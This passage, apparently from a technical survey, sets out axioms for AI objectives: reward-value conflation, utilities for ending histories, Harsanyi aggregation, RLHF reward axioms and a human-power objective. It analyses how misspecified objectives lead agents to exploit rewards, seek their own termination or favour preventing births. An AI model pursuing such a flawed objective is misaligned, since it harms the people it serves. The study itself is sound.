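The usual method has no V, so it puts whatever viewers expect into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. We can picture the states as a valley with reward 0, a steep slope with reward −1 and a summit with a large reward M. A robot that tries to leave the valley reaches the slope with a small probability ε at each step. From the slope it can stay or move to the summit, and from the summit it always returns to the valley.

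Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the valley, one on the slope and one at the summit. The best policy keeps going round and earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the slope is +1 instead of −1, because viewers liked to see the robot there. Under the learned reward, going round earns (20 + 1)/102 ≈ 0.21 per step, but staying on the slope earns 1. The robot climbs to the slope and stays there forever, which is the worst it can do under the true reward.

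Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by a degree of conflation, β. The learned reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value of the state, up to a choice of unit and zero. With the numbers above, the robot gets stuck on the slope once β exceeds about 6%. They prove in their first theorem that for any fixed β above zero, the robot gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

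A second theorem shows that a common way of learning rewards can produce complete conflation. Suppose viewers compare pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips, so only the values of the two end states can affect the choice. A method that doesn't model values separately treats them as rewards, and with unlimited data that connect all the states, the reward it learns is V plus a constant. In the three-state example, this reward traps the robot whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01.

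Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other environments where the robot can visit the most rewarding states only rarely, but can linger in states that are useful for reaching them and bad in themselves. They proved the effect only for the three-state example, and they doubt that a learned reward would ever be an exact mixture of reward and value in practice. With longer clips, the usual method learns a blend of the two, and its harm depends on the environment. The robot has much less to exploit if it can't repeat the useful step, as when a door can be unlocked only once.

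### Histories that stop, and histories that never do

An objective meant to work in every environment also has to rank histories its designer never considered. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines this problem for AIXI, whose beliefs are a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind that predict its next observation. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next observations after a given history may add up to less than 1.

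The missing probability can be read as the chance that the history ends there, which researchers have called a chance of death. A utility function must then give a number to every finite history as well as to every infinite one. The missing probability can also be read as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability, and needs a rule for choosing among acts. The paper studies the rule that values each act at its lowest expected utility in the set.

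The choice between these readings can reverse a decision. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards have the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a stop means death, with no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. But if a stop means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, since every reward is either 1 or 2. The value x of always taking action 2 satisfies x = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + ½x), so x = 4/3 and action 2 is better.

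If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation is as bad as death. If every reward is negative, an agent that takes the death reading does best by ending its history as soon as possible. So adding a constant to every reward, which makes no difference when all histories go on forever, can make an agent seek or avoid its own end. The paper finds no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but concedes that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

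Histories that never end raise a different problem, because a well-defined utility function can then have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

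The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name is a different condition, which concerns probabilities. The button example violates the paper's requirement because waiting forever has utility 0, while waiting a million steps and then pressing the button has a utility of almost 1.

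With finitely many actions and observations, continuity guarantees an optimal policy. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value. Infinitely many of them agree on the first step, infinitely many of those also agree on the second, and so on, which defines a limiting policy. By continuity, this policy has the best possible value. Continuity fails for the button because the limiting policy is to wait forever, which has value 0, while the values in the sequence approach 1.

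A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous if the discount is a fixed number below 1, because late steps hardly matter. For example, if a press at step t earns 0.9ᵗ × (1 − 1/t), the best time to press is step 4. Objectives with a discount of 1 or more, which some of the axioms in earlier sections allow, are not guaranteed to be continuous. They may still have an optimal policy, since continuity is sufficient for one but not necessary. A utility of 1 if the vase never breaks and 0 if it does is not continuous, because the vase could break after any number of safe steps. A robot that can keep the vase safe forever still has an optimal policy under this utility.

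## Axioms for an objective that serves several people

So far the objective has expressed the preferences of one person. But a household robot may work for two people who want different things, and a language model may work for millions. Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that such an agent must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if it satisfies a few weak axioms. The proof assumes that these people agree about the probabilities.

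### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose a robot works for Alice and Bob. The theorem has four premises:

- *Rational individuals*: Alice's and Bob's preferences over lotteries each satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so utility functions u_A and u_B express them.
- *A rational robot*: the robot's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so a utility function u expresses them.
- *Shared probabilities*: Alice, Bob and the robot agree on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome.
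- *Pareto indifference*: if Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot.

It follows that there are weights w_A and w_B and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

u(L) = w_A · u_A(L) + w_B · u_B(L) + c

To see why, we can plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for Alice and for Bob. If two lotteries share a point, both people are indifferent between them, so the robot must be too. The robot's utility therefore depends only on the point. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and its utility for the robot is also halfway between theirs, because the robot maximises expected utility. Other mixtures work the same way, so the robot's utility changes at a constant rate along every straight line between points. It must then be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, plus a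 constant.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pitis accepts them in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, so that a robot may oppose a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. To get positive weights, we also require the robot to prefer any lottery that someone ranks higher and nobody ranks lower. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an objective that violates the Pareto condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

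The premises rule out any concern for how benefits are distributed. Suppose the robot has one concert ticket, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. With equal weights, giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin all have the same value. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. A robot that agreed would violate independence, under which a mixture can't be better than both of its parts. Suppose instead that the robot can give Alice and Bob 5 units of utility each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets nothing. Both people are indifferent, so the robot must be as well, even though the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. The next section describes an objective, built from human power, that is averse to inequality.

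### What the weights compare

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Alice wants the house warm and Bob wants it cool, and each gives 1 to the preferred temperature and 0 to the other. With equal weights, the two options tie. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could give Bob's preferred temperature 10 instead of 1, and then equal weights would favour a cool house. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out, a theorem of this kind can't guarantee equal weights unless the scales of the utilities have an independent meaning.

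We could scale everyone's utility to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. But suppose heat is dangerous for Bob, who has a weak heart, while Alice merely dislikes wearing a jumper. The gap between worst and best is still 1 for each of them, so the robot treats the two concerns as equally important.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of turning out to be Alice or Bob. Such a person should maximise the average of Alice's and Bob's utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a veil-of-ignorance argument. The argument is appealing, but it assumes that the two utilities can be compared, since the chooser must already know how being cold as Alice compares with being ill as Bob.

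Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility summarises choices between lotteries and need not measure how well someone's life goes. If Alice's utility is the square root of her wellbeing, adding her utility to Bob's doesn't add up their wellbeing. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk nevertheless defend Harsanyi's argument for summing, a method that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted. Harsanyi's theorem reduces a designer's choice of an objective for n people to n − 1 ratios between weights, but someone still has to justify those ratios.

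### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem fails without the premise of shared probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

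If the robot splits the cake, each person gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. But a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30w_A, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30w_B, where the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. None of these values depends on the colour. Critch and Russell show that breaking ties by colour doesn't help either.

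The solution is to let the weights change. Imagine plotting every policy by its expected utility for Alice, according to Alice's beliefs, and for Bob, according to Bob's. The robot may choose a policy at random, so these points form a convex set. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. Such a policy lies on the edge of the set, where it maximises w_A · E_A[u_A] + w_B · E_B[u_B] for some weights. Each expectation is a sum over the possible observations o, so after seeing o the robot should maximise

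w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[u_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[u_B | o]

Here P_A(o) is the probability that Alice gave to the observation beforehand, and E_A[u_A | o] is her expected utility given that observation, according to her own beliefs. The robot therefore multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it has seen. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 27, splitting it 20, and giving it to Bob 3. If Alice also gives the next observation nine times the probability that Bob does, the ratio of their weights will be 81 to 1.

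Critch and Russell state their theorem as an equivalence, but the converse needs positive weights. If Bob's weight is 0, a robot that throws away cake Alice doesn't want still maximises the formula, although giving the cake to Bob would be better for him and no worse for her.

Because the weights shift, new information changes what the robot pursues as well as its beliefs about how to get it. If its camera can't detect colour, the weights stay equal and it splits the cake. With a better camera, it gives the whole cake to one person. The designer therefore can't rank the three ways of dividing the cake before choosing the sensors, as they could with a score for a clean room. The robot still acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is unsure whose beliefs about the world are right and counts only the utility of the person who is right. By that measure, free information still can't lower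 its expected utility.

The robot also probably should not honour such bets. If the true chance of a red cake is p, the bet gives Alice 30p on average and Bob 30(1 − p), for a total of 30. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40 whatever p is. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about p. Pitis therefore suggests keeping the weights fixed and evaluating everyone's utility with the same probabilities, such as the robot's own.

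The better version depends on the axiom's purpose. Critch and Russell want to make it attractive to share an AI system, so that two nations, for example, don't race to build one each. Each nation will use its own beliefs to judge a joint system, so the shifting weights may make an agreement possible. But Critch and Russell acknowledge that the losing side may not want to honour the agreement after the observation. If the robot already serves both people and knows more than either, the version with shared probabilities serves them better.

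### When people discount the future differently

People who agree about every fact may still differ in patience. Suppose Alice multiplies the value of everything by 0.9 for each step of delay, and Bob multiplies it by 0.5. If the robot weights them equally, a reward that both of them value at 1 counts for

- 1 if it comes now
- (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 after one step
- (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 after two steps

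The first step of delay multiplies the value by 0.70 and the second by about 0.76, so no single discount factor fits both steps. The multiplier rises towards 0.9 with each further step, because Alice's share of the remaining value keeps growing.

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. Suppose two plans differ in value by d_A for Alice and d_B for Bob from the next step onwards. Before that step, the differences are γ_A · d_A and γ_B · d_B, where γ_A and γ_B are the two people's discounts. By Harsanyi's theorem, the robot adds these up with weights w_A and w_B. If the robot's ranking also ignores the past, the same weights apply after the step, and dynamic consistency requires some discount γ such that

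w_A · γ_A · d_A + w_B · γ_B · d_B = γ · (w_A · d_A + w_B · d_B)

If Bob is indifferent between two plans, then d_B = 0 and so γ = γ_A. Similarly, γ = γ_B if Alice is indifferent between two plans. These two results contradict each other unless the two discounts are equal or one person has no weight.

An agent that ignores the conflict can end up with the worst plan available. In Pitis's example, an agent can either work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 per step with a discount of 0.5, work is worth 0.3 per step with a discount of 0.9, and the agent adds the two totals. Working forever is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays at the first step and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever,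 which is worth 1.00.

Multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount after every step fixes this. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. This requires only the one extra number per objective mentioned earlier.

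Disagreement about facts makes a shared objective depend on information, but differences in patience do not. A weighted sum of two people's discounted totals assigns every history a utility, regardless of what anyone believes or observes. This objective satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and lacks only the Markov form.

But if the agent is consistent, the less patient objective soon has almost no weight. After ten steps, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play. The agent also stays bound by the first day's weights even if preferences change. Pitis therefore proposes *historical discounting*, which pulls the weights slightly back towards current preferences at each step. In one version of the example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With a strong pull towards its original plan, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays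 every tenth step. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent, but by the first day's preferences this plan is worth 3.105, close to the 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

### Learning one reward from many people's comparisons

Harsanyi's theorem takes people's utilities as given, but developers of language models usually have only annotators' judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a single reward function to all the annotators' judgments and train the model to score highly on it.

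Axioms for this process constrain an *aggregation rule*, which turns any set of comparisons into a reward. Harsanyi's Pareto condition links an objective to the preferences of one fixed group, whereas an aggregation rule must satisfy its axioms for every possible group. Some axioms compare the rule's results on two different sets of data, so no single objective can satisfy or violate them. For example, *winner monotonicity* requires that if the response with the highest reward rises in someone's ranking, it still has the highest reward.

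Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 is the best-known result about rules for combining people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists its conditions. The rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions always copy the same person's ranking. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's because it leaves open how the weights would change if people's preferences changed.

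*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests the standard methods against two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some available reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the method ranks the responses as that function does. The paper represents each response as a list of numerical features and its reward, r, as a weighted sum of them. The usual method, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, chooses the weights that minimise the total of ln(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all comparisons.

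Ge and colleagues prove that this method violates both axioms, as does every method that minimises a loss from a very broad class of convex functions. A small example, based loosely on their proof, has four responses with two features, detail and politeness, measured relative to response C. Two-thirds of the annotators give 1 point per unit of detail and 2 per unit of politeness. The rest want short answers and subtract 1 point per unit of detail. Every annotator compares every pair of responses.

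| Response | Detail | Politeness | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0002 |

Every annotator prefers D to C, but the fitted reward ranks C above D. The annotators disagree about every other pair, and the best compromise on those pairs gives about 0.35 per unit of detail and 0.17 per unit of politeness. D and C are so similar that reversing them adds almost nothing to the loss. The method also violates the second axiom, because it could have chosen the majority's ranking, A, B, D, C, which the majority's own scores produce.

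The violations of Pareto optimality come partly from restricting the reward function to a weighted sum of features. For instance, if responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can never rank the middle response first. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work found no violation when each response could have any reward. With the restriction, even a rule based only on the majority preference in each pair must sometimes override a unanimous preference.

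Their own rule avoids both failures. It counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it considers the responses that some weighted sum can put there while respecting unanimous preferences and the places already filled, and picks the one with the highest count. In the example, A beats three rivals, B two, D one and C none, so the rule outputs A, B, D, C. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and winner monotonicity, provided that a weighted sum of the features can express each annotator's ranking. They also prove that sometimes no such sum can express the majority's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption about annotators and measure how much each response's reward must depart from a weighted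 sum to meet the axioms. These adjustments don't carry over to new responses, so they also search for a plain weighted sum with few violations. On a data set of real annotators, it had 16% fewer violations than the standard method.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that making the reward function more flexible isn't enough to solve the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a data set on which the fitted reward violates both axioms. For small neural networks of any fixed width from two up, with limits on the size of their parameters, they construct one on which it violates Pareto optimality. They conjecture that the same is true of much larger networks. These are worst cases, built with more responses than the given reward function can fit freely, so we can't infer from them how often real reward models,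 which are neural networks, reverse a unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. This makes unanimity more important, because three principles all agree far more often than hundreds of annotators do. If a reward function violates Pareto optimality in this setting, a response can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less harmful.

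They also find that the standard method's fitted weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. A comparison's direction is the mix of features that separates the two responses, and its length is the size of the difference. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the fitted reward and how closely it points in that voter's direction. If the reward opposed a change that every voter wants, turning it towards that change would bring it closer to all of them and lower every voter's loss. Real data never cover all directions perfectly evenly, but it is easy to rescale the differences to equal length, and in the example above this alone puts D above C.

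Majority consistency fails even when the data are perfectly balanced. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of voters have one set of preferences and 49% have another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% entirely, though many designers would prefer a compromise. A shift of two percentage points would then reverse the reward.

### Should there be one objective for everyone?

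Some critics object to the whole approach. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues from population ethics that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. One of its examples is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which starts from four plausible conditions. Suppose ten people each have a very high welfare of 100.

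1. Raising them to 101 and adding many people at a welfare of 1 doesn't make things worse.
2. If enough people were added, levelling everyone to 2 is at least as good.
3. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better.
4. The original ten people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 3.

The first three steps imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original ten, and the fourth implies that it isn't. Every complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this, because the result is still a single ranking.

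Eckersley would let the system leave some comparisons open, or hold probabilities over several rankings. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must stay open, because if the first three hold, transitivity settles the fourth.

The impossibility theorem doesn't affect Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes a fixed group of people. Many robots also never affect who exists, though Eckersley replies that systems that allocate medical care or control weapons do. Defenders of objectives can also argue that the impossibility theorem proves that our intuitions conflict, not that objectives are incoherent. An objective that adds up welfare satisfies the first three conditions and violates the fourth, and some philosophers accept this. Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while there is so little agreement. That is a good reason for caution, but leaving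 comparisons open doesn't tell the system what to do. He considers doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, and finds none of them ideal. If the system instead assigns probabilities to several objectives and maximises their probability-weighted average, it has a single objective again.

Tan and colleagues criticize the use of preferences. People may be unable to compare some options even for themselves, so they may have no utility functions to add up. What annotators report can also differ from what matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether the copyright holders should have a veto. Tan and colleagues add that no computer could work out the best plan for all of humanity, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and that such a planner would concentrate enormous power. They would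 instead align each kind of system with norms that the affected people negotiate for its role, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road.

Some of these objections apply more to a way of using the sum of utilities than to the sum itself. If central planning works badly, an objective that adds up utilities will favour leaving most decisions to individuals. Aggregation is also still possible when preferences are incomplete, since economists have extended the theory to people with sets of utility functions, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts. The objection about power is harder to answer because it concerns who would control the system and choose the weights.

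When people disagree about the norms, they also need a procedure for choosing them, which raises the problems of social choice again. Tan and colleagues reply that people find it easier to agree on a few norms than on a scale for ranking every outcome, and that where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, each side can run its own system. If negotiation fails, they would use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But a designer then has to judge what each person could reasonably accept, which is a comparison between people much like the one Harsanyi's weights require.

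## An objective derived from axioms about human power

Harsanyi's theorem shows how to combine people's utilities, but not what those utilities should measure. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose measuring human power, meaning the capability to attain a wide range of goals. They build an objective for an AI system in five levels: a person's capability to attain one goal, that person's power, everyone's power at one moment, power over a whole history, and power when the future is uncertain. At each level they state axioms and prove what form the formula must take, but several parts of the result are choices.

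The AI system, called a robot, has a world model that gives the probability of each next state after everyone has acted. It also has a set of possible goals for each person and a model of how that person would behave under each goal, but it forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the heating is on. An assumption called *coverage* requires every state to belong to at least one of each person's possible goals.

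*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presented an earlier version of the objective, with several formulas chosen for convenience. It also had a built-in model of people, in which they expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. The 2026 version derives most of the formulas from axioms and lets the designer supply the model of people. In a small experiment in the earlier paper, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a grid. The robot was not told which cell the person wanted to reach and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

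### Capability to attain one goal

A person's capability C for a goal is a number from 0 to 1. It may depend only on the probabilities of what happens if the person pursues the goal while the robot follows its own policy. C is 1 exactly when the person has already attained the goal, and 0 exactly when they have no chance of attaining it. Until the person attains the goal, C depends only on the probability distribution of C at the next step. This dependence must be continuous and strictly increasing, and must satisfy a version of the independence axiom.

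The next step's capability is therefore like the prize in a lottery, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies. It follows that C(s) = F(E[f(C(s′))]) for some continuous, increasing functions f and F, where s′ is the next state. The axioms prove no more than this. Heitzig and Potham then make what they call a pragmatic choice of the simplest functions, which gives

C(s) = γₕ · E[C(s′)]

The discount γₕ, between 0 and 1, reflects that a goal may stop mattering before the person attains it. For example, if Alice can get the heating on in three steps with 80% probability, and γₕ = 0.9, her capability is 0.9³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.58.

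The functions f(x) = √x and F(x) = 0.9x² also satisfy the axioms but give different results. If a coin toss decides whether Alice attains her goal at the next step or never, the linear form gives 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 and the alternative gives 0.9 × (½)² = 0.225. The linear form has the advantage that C is a discounted probability, which is easy to interpret and compute.

### One person's power

The next level combines a person's capabilities for all their possible goals into their individual power, I. Power must not depend on how we label the goals, and it must rise with each capability. Comparisons between two states must ignore any goal that is equally attainable in both, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. These four axioms make power an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C), over the goals. Three more axioms determine the functions:

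- *Reliability preference*: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f strictly convex.
- *Delay invariance*: multiplying all capabilities by the same discount never changes which of two states gives more power. This makes f a power function, C^ζ, with ζ > 1.
- *Composition additivity*: if someone plays two unrelated games at once, and each goal is a pair of goals from the two games, their powers add up. This makes the outer function a logarithm.

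The result, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. If we ignore discounting and the goal a person has already attained, as they do in most of their examples, someone who can choose between two certain goals has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can attain any of four goals with probability ½ has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both people would have the same power.

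Setting ζ = 2 is a choice, and the argument for it is symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log₂ k bits of power. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is the negative of the first figure when ζ = 2. But the framework excludes this second case, because coverage means there is always one goal with a capability of 1, so power can't be negative.

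Reliability preference is also open to doubt. If Alice's capabilities for two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82. So a robot may have reason to make her easier goal even easier at the expense of the harder one, which may be the only one she cares about.

As printed, two of the axioms don't fit the rest of the framework. Delay invariance concerns states where every capability is lower than in some other state by the same factor. Coverage implies that some capability is always exactly 1, so no such states exist. Weakening coverage to require only that some goal always remain attainable would solve this, but power could then be negative.

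Composition additivity conflicts with discounting. Suppose Alice can independently switch on a lamp and a radio, each in one step. With γₕ = 0.9, her capability for each is 0.9. The proof multiplies these to get 0.81 for having both on, but she can have both on after one step, so her capability for both is 0.9. The error is small if γₕ is close to 1. The formula still works as a definition, but the axioms don't strictly imply it.

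### Everyone's power at one moment

Many of the axioms for combining people's powers into present power, P, resemble those for combining goals. P doesn't depend on people's names, it rises with each person's power, and comparisons ignore anyone whose power is the same in both states. Delay invariance applies again, and so does additivity, but only when there is a single person. *Disempowerment focus* adds that including one more person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. *Inequality aversion* requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. The formula is

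P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all people and ξ > 0 sets the strength of inequality aversion.

Heitzig and Potham derive the exponential from delay invariance together with either inequality aversion or an axiom that limits trade-offs between people. Disempowerment focus makes both of the latter unnecessary, because it implies that a person's contribution levels off as their power grows, and only one of the shapes that delay invariance allows levels off. Delay invariance and disempowerment focus together therefore imply inequality aversion.

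If Alice and Bob have 5 bits each and ξ = 1, P is 4 bits. If one has 10 bits and the other none, P is slightly below 0. A plain sum of their bits, which Harsanyi's theorem would allow, is 10 in both cases.

The formula also protects a person's last choice. Suppose Alice and Bob have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and P = 0. If Alice falls to 0 bits, her term becomes 1. Bob's term is positive however powerful he becomes, so the sum exceeds 1, P is negative, and no gain to Bob can make up for Alice's loss.

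But with ξ = 1, this protection holds only against one other person. If Alice, Bob and Carol have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If Alice loses her bit while the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. With a million others who have 1 bit each, a gain of 1.5 millionths of a bit for each of them is enough to outweigh Alice's loss. To protect Alice's bit against any gain to k others, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1), or about 20 for a million people. Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 in 2025 and appealed to the idea of minimal individual rights. The 2026 version leaves ξ open, and a designer who wants to guarantee such rights would have to raise it as the population grows.

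Inequality aversion doesn't guarantee equal shares of resources either. If a person's power in bits is the square of their share, splitting a resource evenly between two people gives each ¼ bit and makes the sum 1.68. Giving everything to one person lowers the sum to 1.5, so the robot would do that.

### Power over a whole history

The fourth level gives each history a total, T, based on the values of P along the way. One axiom requires that putting the same beginning in front of two histories never reverse their order. By Koopmans's theorem of 1960, this leads to a constant discount γᵣ from one step to the next. Another axiom, impatience, makes γᵣ less than 1. Delay invariance then leaves three families of formulas. One adds up the discounted values of P, another favours power that is uneven over time, and the third favours steady power:

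T = −log₂ Σ γᵣᵘ · 2^(−ηP(sᵤ)), with η > 0

Here sᵤ is the state after u steps. With η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9, a history with 3 bits at each of two steps has a total of 2.07. A history with 5 bits and then 1 has a total of 1.06, and one with 1 bit and then 5 has a total of 0.92.

One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms already implies that η is positive, although they present the sign as a choice, made because they want the robot to reduce inequality over time. The axiom is disempowerment focus, which at this level states that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing. In the other two families, such a state would make the total infinite.

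This axiom can make the robot prefer to end a history early, because a history that has ended counts as if everyone had unlimited power from then on. Suppose Alice is the only person, η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.99. A final state in which she has 0 bits of power adds 1 to the sum. If one more step, in which she has 3 bits, comes before that state, the two together add ⅛ + 0.99 = 1.115. A smaller sum means more power, so the robot would rather end the history immediately. It would prefer to continue only if she had more than about 6.6 bits in the extra step. As we saw earlier, agents whose rewards are all negative have the same problem.

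The problem disappears if all histories are equally long, or if disasters lead to states that go on forever, as a permanent coma does in one of the examples from 2025. A designer would have to ensure this when building the world model. The number of people raises a similar problem, since P is 2 for two people with 3 bits each but only 1.42 for three such people. A robot that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them. Heitzig and Potham expect issues with population ethics in very large settings, but this one already arises with two people and a possible third birth.

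### Uncertainty and the robot's choice of action

Long-term power, L, combines the totals of all the histories that might follow from the present state. The axioms again leave three families, which are neutral towards uncertainty, attracted to it or averse to it. Here no axiom excludes any of them. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion, so that the robot will try to reduce uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)], with ρ > 0

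If ρ = 1 and T is equally likely to be 1 or 5, then L is 1.91, well below the average of 3.

For ρ = 1, the robot can also compute L step by step:

−2^(−L(s)) = −2^(−ηP(s)) + γᵣ · E[−2^(−L(s′))]

This is a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward in each state is −2^(−ηP(s)). If η is also 1, the reward is a sum with one term, −2^(−ξI), for each person. The objective then has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires, with this term as each person's "utility". It is averse to inequality in power because the term rises more and more slowly as a person's power grows.

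The robot picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power expected after the action. With βᵣ = 5, an action worth one bit more is 32 times as likely. The maximisation is "soft" because the formulas probably miss some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed L as high as possible might sacrifice those aspects. The drawback is that every available action has some chance of being chosen. Heitzig and Potham note that such a robot would have a small but positive probability of pressing a switch that destroys the world.

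### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham apply the objective to several toy models. In the first, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If the right option is e^β times as likely to be picked as any one wrong option, the robot will probably offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. With six options, the person picks the right one 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20, they would pick the right one only 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits.

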